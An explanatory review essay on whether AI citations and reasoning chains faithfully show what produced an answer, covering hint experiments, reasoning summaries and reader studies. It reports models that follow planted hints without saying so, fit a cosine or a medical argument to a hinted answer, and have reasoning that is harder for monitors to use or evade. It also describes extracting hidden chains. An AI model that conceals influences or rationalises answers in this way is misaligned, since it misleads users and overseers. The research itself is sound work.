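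The researchers then copied internal values from one run into the other, one part of the network at a time. After each copy, they measured how much more likely the model was to write an opening bracket, which starts a citation, than a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. If copying a part's values from the run with the relevant document made a citation more likely in the other run, that part had influenced whether the model cited.

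The most telling result came from copying the values computed at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other. This could restore the citation or remove it, even though the question was identical in both runs. Those values apparently already reflected that the same name occurred in the document. Many other parts of the network contributed in later layers. Disrupting a single one could remove more than 60% of the preference for citing, but none could produce a citation alone.

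The values computed at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive for whether the model cited the document. One would expect them to be crucial if citing depended on having taken the answer from the document. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide whether to cite in parallel with producing the answer, and may base that decision on shortcuts such as matching names.

They also changed the strength of the parts they had identified. Strengthening some by a fifth restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening others removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. Neither change had much effect on the answers, which is good evidence that citing is partly separable from answering.

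The evidence that names alone trigger a citation is weaker. Every supporting document both named its subject and answered the question, so the network might have been detecting relevance rather than a repeated name. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would have been a better test. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how much that process overlaps with the one that produces the citation.

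It is also unclear how far the mechanism extends beyond this one model and its single-document prompts. Strengthening the same parts of the model on 6,808 questions with several documents raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. The parts therefore affect citations there too, but the model still almost always failed.

### What "used" means when memory and passage agree

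Suppose the model, when asked what year the bridge opened, gives the answer 1931 a probability of 0.80 without any passages and 0.99 with them. Such cases must be common. The passages had a causal effect because they made the answer more likely, but the model would probably have given the same answer without them. Whether it "used" them depends on which of these facts we go by, and Wallat and colleagues' definition does not say how large a causal effect has to be.

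The substitution test avoids the question by altering the passages so that they conflict with the model's memory, then checking which one the answer follows. Abbas and colleagues identified 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages. When the passages were altered, the model followed them in 191 of those cases. Evidently, a model that can recall a fact won't necessarily answer from memory.

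The other 29 cases are harder to interpret than the label suggests. The model may have ignored the passages from the start, or it may equally have read the date from them in the original run and relied on memory only when the edited date conflicted with it. The test shows what the model does when a passage contradicts its memory, and what it did when the two agreed can only be inferred.

### When the origin of a true answer matters

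Like the tenant, a user who asks about the bridge is not harmed if the model takes the right year from its training and then cites a reliable page that gives it. She might even be better off with a model that relies on its training. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967 when asked when the first iPhone came out, because it followed an altered passage. Its citation was faithful, since it did use the passage, but the answer was forty years too early.

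Where an answer came from matters more when the sources disagree. Suppose four of the five passages give the year as 1934, but the model answers 1931 from its training and cites the only passage that agrees. The user opens the page, finds 1931, and takes it as confirmation. The page is evidence for 1931, but the model selected it because it matched the answer, and the citation doesn't show that the other four passages disagree.

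Whether the model used the cited document also matters when a non-expert can't judge the document herself. Wallat and colleagues want a guarantee that the model used it, so that people can judge an answer by the credibility of its source. If a medical journal does contain the claim, the journal's reputation counts just as much however the model arrived at the answer. But a non-expert who can't follow the article has to trust that the claim is there, and she has less reason to do so if the model cited the article because a drug's name appeared in both the article and the answer.

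This problem probably matters most in practice for facts that change. When a company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and updates its help page, the update acts as an unplanned substitution test. An assistant that answers from memory may still say 30 days and cite the new page. A customer who opens the link can catch the error, but one who relies on the citation without opening it will assume the answer is as current as the page.

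Wallat and colleagues suggest that systems should omit the citation in such cases or name "model memory" as the source. This requires identifying which statements came from memory. The best methods that Abbas and colleagues tried compare the model's predictions at the disputed date with and without the passages. These methods did much better than guessing, with average scores of about 0.79. But they mostly detect whether a fact is in the model's memory, and models often take such facts from the passages anyway. When the researchers used these scores to flag suspect claims, at most 45% of the flagged claims had come from memory, so a "model memory" label based on them would be wrong more often than right.

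## Planted hints: whether reasoning chains report what changed the answer

Abbas, Zia and Windridge changed a date in the retrieved passages to find out where an answer came from. Researchers test reasoning chains similarly, but they add something to the question. Suppose a model picks option A in a multiple-choice question about chemistry. The researcher asks again, adding a sentence that says a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now picks C, the added sentence probably changed its answer, because nothing else in the input differs. A faithful chain would report that influence instead of working through the chemistry and arriving at C without mentioning the professor.

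### Counting the mentions

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 four-option questions, first without a hint and then with a hint pointing to an option the model did not choose. On the second run, 640 answers stay the same, 300 change to the hinted option, and 60 change to one of the other two. The researcher reads the reasoning chains for the 300 answers that changed to the hinted option. If 108 of those chains mention the hint, the rate is 108/300, or 36%.

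That figure is probably too low. A model's answers vary from run to run, so some of the 300 would have moved to the hinted option even without the hint, and omitting the hint from those chains isn't an error. The 60 stray answers can be used to estimate how many of the 300 this applies to. They moved to the two options the hint doesn't point to, so random variation apparently moves about 30 answers to each option, and presumably moved about 30 to the hinted one too. Without those 30, the rate is 108/270, or 40%.

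In general, suppose that questions have *k* options, *S* answers move to the hinted option, *R* move to other options, and *M* of the *S* chains mention the hint. Then:

corrected rate = *M* / (*S* − *R* / (*k* − 2))

The formula assumes that chance changes are equally likely to land on any option and that the chains behind them don't mention the hint, but neither assumption is quite true. For example, a model that alternates between A and C will change to C by chance more often than to B. A better method is to run each question twice without a hint and measure directly how often the answer changes to each option.

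*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, describes a test in which the model is less likely to match the hint by chance. The researchers use only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and every hint suggests a wrong answer. They also have the model answer in its own words instead of choosing from four options, which makes a random guess much less likely to match the hint.

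### Results from 2023 to 2026

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes an early version of the experiment, which Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models then often picked that letter when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

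In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open models, which anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. For each question, six different hints pointed to the same wrong answer. Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether each chain cited the hint as a reason for the answer. With the five text hints, the models switched to the wrong answer 10,276 times, and the chain cited the hint as a reason in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

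| Hint | Content | Switches | Chains that credit the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes it is C | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag in the question gives C as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects C | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Unauthorised access to the answer key showed C | 3,232 | 79.4% |

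The two hints that reasoning chains reported least often most resemble ordinary conversation. People often tell an assistant what their doctor thinks or what it told them last week, but they rarely paste in a stolen answer key. Young suggests that training encourages models to flag rule-breaking, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

He counts every switch to the target as caused by the hint, so the rates for weak hints may be too low. His sixth hint contained no text and only moved the target to the top of the list. It produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs. If chance caused all of these, and also caused 186 of the 650 switches under the consistency hint, the rate for that hint would rise from 35.5% to about 50%. The same correction would raise the rate for the professor hint only from 54% to 59%.

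DeepSeek-R1 credited the hint in 74.8% of Young's cases, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young points out that his hints were more explicit, that DeepSeek may have updated the model, and that the two judges may have applied different criteria. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that the model improved. Comparisons within Young's study are safer, and there the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models did better than their predecessors. Model size made little difference.

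Young also searched the chains and the final answers for words such as "professor" or "grader". They appeared in about 87.5% of chains but only 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but an answer to a multiple-choice question may be only a letter and a sentence, too short to include most of what the chain contains. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually see no mention of the hint.

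### Why the rate depends on the judge

In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young graded the same 10,276 chains in three ways. Searching for set phrases gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%, although the paper's breakdown by hint implies about 82%. Using the same search, but having a panel of three models judge the chains it didn't match, gave 82.6%. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader gave the 69.7% reported above.

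Most of the disagreement concerns chains that mention the hint without saying it influenced the answer. In a typical one, the model notes that the professor suggested B, writes that it has carefully analysed the chemistry, and concludes that it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude counts it as a failure because the chain presents the professor's view as incidental. For the professor hint, the search and panel passed 883 chains that Claude failed, while Claude passed only two that they failed.

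Young considers both readings defensible, but Claude's is better for learning what produced the answer. In all these cases, the model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is misleading unless the switch was due to chance. A mention of the professor's opinion may be enough for someone who only wants to know that it was in the input.

The choice of judge also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the search and panel as judge, at 98.9%, and seventh with Claude as judge, at 68.3%.

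Which trials a study counts can matter even more. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reports that they mentioned hints in only 20.7% of trials under an ordinary prompt. But his total includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. In one, the question was what GDP stands for, and a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Gross Domestic Product" and didn't mention the tag. Its explanation was still complete, because the tag hadn't changed the answer.

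In Mehta's main experiment, models followed the hint 1,281 times and mentioned it in 899 of those cases (70%). That is close to Young's figure, but some prompts told models to look for hints, which must have raised the rate. Other prompts told models that someone was monitoring them. Mehta also searched the models' responses for keywords. If a company withholds a model's full chain, a low rate such as GPT-5.2's 2.0% may show only that the visible response was brief.

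### Cues the user did not type

An assistant that can read a user's email or notes can pick up her opinions without being told them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this on 15 open models, including recent large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model's input includes material suggesting that the user is liberal or conservative. This material appears in either the user's message or a tool result, and it is either a plain summary or raw emails, messages, notes or browsing history.

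The researchers checked whether each chain recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, a stricter standard than mentioning the preference. On all 15 models, chains recorded this decision less often when the preference came through a tool instead of the user's own message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. Answers that matched the preference without a recorded decision were 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tools than with the user's own message.

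Chance may account for part of this gap. The user favoured each side of a two-sided question in half of the samples, so an answer that took a side regardless of her preference would match it half the time. Across the four conditions, answers matched in 43 to 58% of cases. Gema and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out questions on which the model took a firm position without any cue, but some of the remaining matches are probably coincidences. If models respond less to cues from tools, coincidences will make up a larger share of the matches in the tool conditions, and the reasoning chains there will look less faithful than they are.

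Another experiment measured how much the reasoning chain helps a reader spot a tailored answer. GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, read the conversations and scored how far each answer catered to the user. With the chain included, it ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71 to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out the chain lowered this by at most two percentage points, so most of what the model could detect was already in the question and the answer.

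When told to name their sources and describe how each one shaped the answer, seven models showed a smaller gap between the two channels and four showed a larger one. In four of the seven, the gap shrank mainly because unrecorded tailoring to cues in the user's own message became more common.

### Why an omission is not a lie

A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, usually made to deceive. A chain that never mentions the professor makes no statement about him. The omission may mislead a reader who assumes the chain lists everything relevant, but it is not by itself evidence of an intent to hide anything.

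Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. After each answer, he asked the model whether it had noticed "any hints, suggested answers, or metadata" and whether they had influenced it. In 99.4% of trials under the ordinary prompt, the models said they had noticed the hint.

But the follow-up question describes what to look for, and the hint is still in the conversation, so the model can find it then even if it didn't affect the first answer. The reply is an explanation given after the fact, and Mehta concedes that the question may have prompted it. His other figures fit poorly with his conclusion. Models followed a hint without mentioning it in 382 responses, and he records a later confirmation for only 65 of them. In the other 317, the models may have confirmed noticing the hint but denied that it influenced them.

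Mehta instructed models to check for hints and report them. His software counted a response as mentioning a hint if it contained a word such as "hint" or "metadata". Every response in his main experiment met this test, as did 68.2% of responses to questions with no hint. He interprets the 68.2% as over-reporting, but it may well include responses that said something like "I see no hints in this question".

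Many omissions also have an innocent explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses an unfaithful chain with an incomplete one. A model's computation is spread across many components at once, so a few paragraphs of text have to leave most of it out. Developers also don't train current models to write down every influence on their answers.

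### Two cases seen from inside a model

Researchers have to look at the model's computation to tell an incomplete chain from one that describes steps the model didn't take. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 by tracing which internal features (patterns of activity that stand for something recognisable) led to an answer. Barez and colleagues describe two cases from that work.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some of the model's internal features worked like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. Others carried out parts of the addition. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method: 6 plus 9 is 15, write 5 and carry the 1, then 3 plus 5 plus 1 is 9, giving 95. It didn't mention anything like the lookup table.

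Barez and colleagues list this among the failures of reasoning chains, but it is a post-hoc explanation, which the model gave when asked afterwards. It shows that such explanations can describe a textbook procedure instead of the one the model used. The textbook procedure is still correct, and a child who wanted to check the sum would learn more from it than from an accurate account of the model's features.

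In the other case, which does involve a chain, the researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem and added that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps, one of which gave a cosine as 0.8, and ended at 4. Tracing showed that it had worked backwards, producing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. In the chain, 0.8 looks like the result of a calculation, and a reader who can't work out the cosine has no way to notice that the model fitted it to the hint.

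### The case against treating a chain as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue from results like these that a chain alone does not explain a model's answer. They say a faithful explanation must meet four conditions. Replacing any step with its opposite must change the answer. The answer must depend on the steps rather than on something else, such as a hint. The steps must include everything critical to the answer. The reasoning must also be sound.

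In one of their examples, a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It incorrectly works out the third side as 16, but then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two and gets the correct perimeter of 30. The written steps would give 33, so the correct value must have come from a computation that the chain doesn't show.

Soundness seems out of place as a condition for faithfulness, because a chain that accurately reported a model's bad reasoning would still be faithful. Barez and colleagues make the same point but still count soundness among the jointly necessary conditions. The other three conditions capture what the hint experiments test, and a chain that omits a decisive hint fails at least completeness.

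Their conclusion is more moderate than their title. They want researchers to keep using chains for communication and monitoring, but to verify a chain before relying on it as an account of the model's reasoning. By their estimate, 217 of 1,000 recent papers on reasoning chains relied on them as such an account, including 14 of 35 on medical AI. These counts are rough because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts. The evidence they collect supports verifying chains, but it doesn't establish how often a chain misleads when nobody has planted a hint.

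### Two replies

Zaman and Srivastava responded to an earlier version of the paper. They mainly argue that a hint can act through the chain without appearing in it. Given a question *q*, the model first writes a chain *c* and then gives an answer *a*. Adding a hint *h* changes the first step to P(*c* | *q*, *h*) and the second to P(*a* | *q*, *h*, *c*). The hint can affect the answer directly in the second step. It can also change which reasons the model writes in the first step. Those reasons then help produce the answer, but the chain doesn't show why the model wrote them and not others.

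To test this, they took chains that had failed to mention a hint, replaced each one with three dots, and checked whether the answer changed. It did for more than 20% of the chains in many settings and for 60% in one. Those chains evidently affected the answer, though many others made no difference to it.

They also found that sampling more chains makes it more likely that at least one mentions the hint. For one small Google model and the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor was close to 90%. But a user normally gets one chain, and a 13% chance of a mention in each chain would be enough to produce this result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 89%.

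METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave a different reply in August 2025, arguing that chains are informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without them. A model that needs to write out intermediate results to reach an answer can't easily leave them out. Following a hint takes no working, so the model doesn't need to write about it.

Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 test collections in which reasoning chains brought large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and often made little difference on knowledge questions such as those in MMLU. Young took most of his questions from MMLU, and Mehta took all of his from it. Both studies therefore tested chains largely on the kind of question where they often make little difference, which helps to explain why the hint experiments give such poor results.

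Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, provide some evidence that the text of a chain can determine an answer. They gave five models the same chain for a medical calculation, after removing any statement of the answer. Agreement between the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, often on a wrong answer. Yet the models were barely more accurate when they wrote their own chains (32%) than when they used no chain (29%). A chain seems able to influence an answer without being necessary for it, and METR's argument applies only where the chain is necessary.

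Even there, a hard task makes an informative chain more likely but doesn't guarantee one, as the experiments with rows of dots showed.

### An ordinary question

Suppose the tenant mentions that her neighbour waited 60 days for his deposit, and the assistant tells her that landlords have 60 days. The reasoning chain covers tenancy law but doesn't mention the neighbour. Suppose also that a remark like this changes the answer in 20 conversations out of 100, and that the chain mentions it in 10 of those 20 and in none of the other 80. That leaves 90 conversations in which the chain doesn't mention the remark, and in 10 of them the remark changed the answer. The omission therefore lowers the chance that the remark changed her answer from 20% to 11%, which is only weak evidence that it had no effect.

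She can learn more by starting a new conversation and asking the question again without mentioning the neighbour's remark. If the answer drops to 30 days, the remark probably made the difference, and repeating the test a few times would make that more certain. This is the same counterfactual test the researchers used, and it requires no knowledge of law or AI. It works only for things she knows the model has read. If the assistant took the 60 days from an old email in her inbox, she may not think to remove it.

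METR's argument helps her with questions that require calculation. The landlord's deadline is a single fact, which the model can recall or copy without any working, so the chain adds little. If she asks what the landlord owes her after deductions for cleaning, two months of unpaid water bills and interest at 4%, the model probably does need to write out the sums. An error in the total is then likely to appear in one of them, where she can find it with a calculator if the product shows her the whole chain rather than a summary.

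## Reasoning summaries: what commercial assistants show their users

The tenant can check the sums only if she can see them. If her assistant runs on Claude, Gemini or one of the GPT models behind ChatGPT, she probably can't see the reasoning chain. At most, she sees a reasoning summary, a shorter text that software writes from the chain and the product shows instead.

### What each company returns

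According to the June 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a guide for developers, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its whole reasoning chain, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returned the raw chain. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, developers get a summary only if they ask for one. A different model writes the summary, and Claude never sees it. AWS's *Extended thinking*, Amazon's guide for customers who use Claude through its cloud service, warns that the summariser's instructions may change, so two summaries can differ for reasons unrelated to Claude's reasoning.

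OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning chain and provides a summary only on request. In its example, a developer asks for the capital of France. The summary, written in the first person, describes wanting to add "just a hint" of the city's charm but aiming for a direct answer, and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris." A reader could easily mistake such a summary for the model's raw reasoning.

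Google too has stopped returning Gemini's reasoning in plain text, according to Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). They say the large providers usually return a block of encrypted text whose readable part is either empty or heavily summarised.

With open models, by contrast, whoever runs the model has everything it writes. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, names DeepSeek-R1 among the models that expose their reasoning chains. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks those who host its open model to return the raw chain by default, and adds that the models it hosts itself won't offer this "for the time being".

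These documents are for developers, and what the tenant sees also depends on the product. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, hides the reasoning by default. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained on the forum Hacker News in April 2026, posting as bcherny, that most people don't look at it and that skipping the summaries makes responses faster. Users can turn the summaries back on.

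OpenAI's models don't always return a reasoning summary when one is requested. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested them on human rights cases under three sets of instructions. The summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, although OpenAI had billed those calls for thousands of reasoning tokens. The researchers did not score the summaries because each was at best a "possibly unfaithful digest" of the reasoning chain. A reply on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, said missing summaries from the older o3 model were "known and expected" under some conditions, particularly when the request included tools.

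The tenant also can't count on getting the chain by asking Claude for it. Several recent Claude models may refuse requests to reveal their reasoning in the answer, and Anthropic labels such refusals "reasoning_extraction". GPT-5.6 and most current Claude models receive their earlier reasoning again on the next turn by default, whereas older models often did not. So when she asks "why 31 March?", a newer model may be able to draw on its earlier chain, but she can't read that chain to check the explanation against it.

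### Why they withhold the chain

The companies explain only briefly why they show summaries. Anthropic writes that summaries prevent "misuse". OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety, and elsewhere OpenAI mentions "safeguards against distillation". Distillation means training one model on another's output, and a competitor learns more from a full chain than from a bare answer. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) accept both distillation and the risk that a chain will contain harmful information as legitimate reasons for reluctance to show full chains.

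There is good evidence for that danger. To demonstrate a security weakness, Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden chains from all three companies' models. Some contained hazardous information even though the visible answer was a refusal. The team also found passwords and personal details, including some that the user had never typed, in chains from sessions that developers had posted publicly. A company that displayed every chain would reveal some of this information.

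Withholding the raw chain from users may also keep it more faithful to the model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise particular content in the chain during training, the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. A company whose customers read every chain would have a constant reason to apply such penalties, because raw reasoning can be rude, confused or alarming. If customers see only a summary, the company can polish that and leave the chain alone. This is a reason to welcome summaries, but it also means that the company is under pressure to make the text users read pleasing.

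Critics mostly object to what users lose. Willison, in *Updated Anthropic model comparison table*, found it frustrating that customers pay for all the reasoning tokens but receive only the summary. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, looked for the model's reasoning in Claude Code's session files and found a 600-character encrypted string with no text. McCanna's warning that nobody should promise a client or a regulator an audit trail based on these files seems right, though "not authentic" is a harsh description of what Anthropic openly calls a summary.

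As a compromise, Davies and Bearman propose giving the raw chains to qualified outsiders but not to the public. That would address the worries about copying and dangerous content fairly well, but it would help the tenant only indirectly, through whatever the outsiders reported about the product she uses.

### From the chain to the answer

A user who sees no reasoning at all has only the answer to go by. To measure how much that leaves out, Young returned to the word search from his hint experiment and sorted the cases by where the hint's words appeared. The models had followed the hint to a wrong answer in 10,506 cases:

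| Where the hint's words appear | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chain and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Chain only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

When the answer left out the hint, the chain still mentioned it 82% of the time. The share of cases in which only the chain mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, with DeepSeek-R1 at 23.7%. Among the hint types, this share was lowest for the professor's opinion (38.7%), which models often repeated in the answer, and highest for the hint about the model's own earlier choice (72.2%).

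The search probably exaggerates the gap. Young's word lists include everyday terms such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", and a chain of several thousand tokens is much more likely to contain one by accident than a one-sentence answer is. For the hint about an earlier choice, the search found a match in roughly four-fifths of the chains, but Claude, applying a stricter reading in the earlier study, passed only about a third. Accidental matches may account for some of the difference.

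Young also read more than 60 of the cases. Most often, the model had reasoned at length and then answered with a single letter. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out in its reasoning chain that A was correct, noted that the answer key gave C, and answered "C". That answer doesn't explain the choice to the user, but it doesn't give a false reason either.

A case from DeepSeek-R1 is more troubling for a non-expert. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, the model's chain gave a medical argument for option B, but the model chose D, the hinted option. It justified D by saying that diabetic patients pass more urine, which dilutes the minerals that encrust a catheter, an argument that appeared nowhere in the chain. Someone without medical training would find this persuasive and could not tell that the model had produced it to fit the hint.

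Young sees evidence in some chains that models plan to conceal things. His most striking example comes from GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote that it would "not explicitly state 'D is false'" to avoid confusion. That sentence shows a plan to leave a judgement about one of the options out of the answer, but it is weak evidence of a plan to hide the hint.

### From the chain to the summary

Young tested no commercial models, but his figures show how much a summary could matter. A reader who saw the answer and a summary that kept every mention of the hint would have found a mention in 88% of his cases. That would have fallen to 33%, the same as for the answer alone, if the summary had left out every mention.

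Nobody appears to have published a test of where real summaries fall between those two figures. The closest work is a small study by Panfilov and colleagues, who compared 18 reasoning chains from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol with the summaries the companies supplied. The chains were about five times as long as the summaries. Some summaries also presented the model as deriving an answer when the chain showed it checking one it already had.

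This evidence is thin. The team can't guarantee that the recovered chains are exact, although on a set of programming problems their lengths closely matched the token counts that the companies reported. The comparison identifies a kind of error that matters for explanation, but with 33 chains and no planted hints, it can't establish how often that error occurs. Suppose the assistant takes the figure of 60 days from the tenant's remark about her neighbour and then looks for reasons to accept it. A summary that reads "working out the deadline under tenancy law" would present the borrowed figure as an independent finding, whereas the chain might have shown where it came from.

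Shortening alone would lose some mentions. If a chain of 50 sentences refers to the neighbour once and the summariser keeps ten sentences at random, the reference has a one in five chance of surviving. Summarisers don't select at random, so they may keep a reference that looks important or drop one that looks like an aside, and a remark that changed the answer can easily look like an aside.

The companies could measure this without publishing any chains. They would repeat the hint experiment, take the cases in which the chain credits the hint, and count how many summaries still do. Outsiders can run the experiment on DeepSeek-R1 with their own summariser, but they would learn little about Anthropic's or OpenAI's summarisers. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report five indicators of how well chains can be monitored, including readability and faithfulness, but none of the five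 compares a chain with the summary that users see.

Some recent Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls, which Anthropic describes as notes for the person watching. When a developer turns summaries on, these updates arrive in the same format as summarised reasoning. A product may therefore show text the model wrote for people to read alongside text condensed from its reasoning, under one heading such as "Thinking".

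### When the chain itself reveals less

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models, meaning that it contains less evidence of the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI added that its concern about Astra evading monitors was based largely on tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade them. Its developer guide now recommends a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the finding may or may not apply to that version.

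A summary can't restore what the reasoning chain omits. If chains become less informative, a summariser will still turn them into fluent paragraphs, and users will see no difference. Google reports a milder version of the same trend for Gemini 4 Argon. It says the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of past models but still legible.

OpenAI also reported that Astra can complete a much larger set of tasks without writing a reasoning chain, as Davies and Bearman note. METR's argument for reading chains doesn't apply to those tasks, and working out the tenant's deductions may already be one of them. Even if the summary shows the sums and she confirms them with her calculator, the model may have reached its total another way.

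## Tests on readers: what people conclude from citations and reasoning

Whatever her assistant shows her, the tenant has to decide whether to believe that her landlord must return the deposit by 31 March. Researchers study decisions like hers by giving people the same kind of answer with and without citations or reasoning, and recording what they conclude.

An explanation can persuade readers without helping them judge whether an answer is right. Suppose that readers who see no explanation accept 60 of 100 right answers and 50 of 100 wrong ones. If an explanation raises those numbers to 75 and 65, readers accept more answers but are no better at telling right from wrong. If the numbers change to 75 and 35, the explanation has helped, and overreliance, or accepting wrong answers, has fallen. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers therefore need to include answers they know to be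 wrong and record which answers readers accept. Asking readers how much they trust an answer is a poor substitute for that record.

### Citations that few people looked at

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online and let each of them ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Of those who saw citations, some got the top results of a Google search for pages relevant to the answer, and the rest got links from other people's questions. After each answer, participants used a slider to rate their trust in it from 1 to 10.

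Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations could be due to chance.

The researchers claim in their abstract that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is weak. In their statistical model, a citation adds 0.39 points to trust, and 0.27 is subtracted if the citation is random, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 over no citation. They did not test whether that gain differs from zero, and given the margins of error it may not. Their one direct comparison covers only answers whose random links somebody checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, slightly below the answers without citations, and that difference could also be due to chance.

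It is also unclear why people rated answers with random links lower. Citations appeared only as numerals, so a random one looked the same as a relevant one until people moved the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. For these answers alone to lower the average by 0.27 points, people would have had to rate them almost 3 points lower than the others, and an average of 7.55 rules that out. Seeing a useless link might also have led people to rate later answers lower, but Ding and colleagues looked for such a drop and didn't find one. The gap may therefore reflect differences between the people in the two groups, or between the questions they asked. The analysis also treats 3,040 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes every difference look more certain than it is.

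The experiment's measure of checking was weak evidence that people had verified an answer, because a mouse can pass over a citation number by accident and a web address alone doesn't show whether the page supports the answer. People gave lower ratings to answers they had checked. The abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when people checked, but doubt may equally have made them check. The researchers' theory that people monitor less closely what they already trust suggests that doubt came first.

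### Sources that lowered reliance on wrong answers

Nobody recorded whether the chatbot's answers in that experiment were right, so the extra trust may have been justified. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with a response from a fictional assistant called Theta. They had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and independently varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with supporting details, and whether it came with clickable sources.

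The supporting details, which Kim and colleagues call explanations, gave reasons why the answer was correct but did not describe how the model had reached it. These explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by a smaller amount and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. The contradictions arose naturally and appeared in only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the difference. The result is still plausible, because a non-expert can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject. For example, the tenant could see that something was wrong if her assistant gave 30 days in one sentence and 14 in the next.

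Citations made people more trusting in one study and more careful in the other, but these results are compatible, because people can feel surer on average and still accept fewer wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also found that sources made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask follow-up questions, which fits the higher trust ratings in Ding and colleagues' study. Most of the answers that Ding and colleagues' participants rated were probably right, and the two studies' results agree on right answers.

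The studies differ mainly in what a reader could do with a source. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Participants were less likely to rely on a wrong answer when its sources contained helpful information. A reader who opens a linked page may find that it contradicts a wrong answer, but the citation number alone can only make that answer look better.

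So the value of a link depends on how many people open it. Suppose that 60% of readers accept a certain wrong answer when it has no link. With a link, 65% of those who don't open it accept the answer, because it looks well sourced, but only 20% of those who open it do. If a share *x* of readers opens the link, the percentage who accept the answer is:

65 − 45*x*

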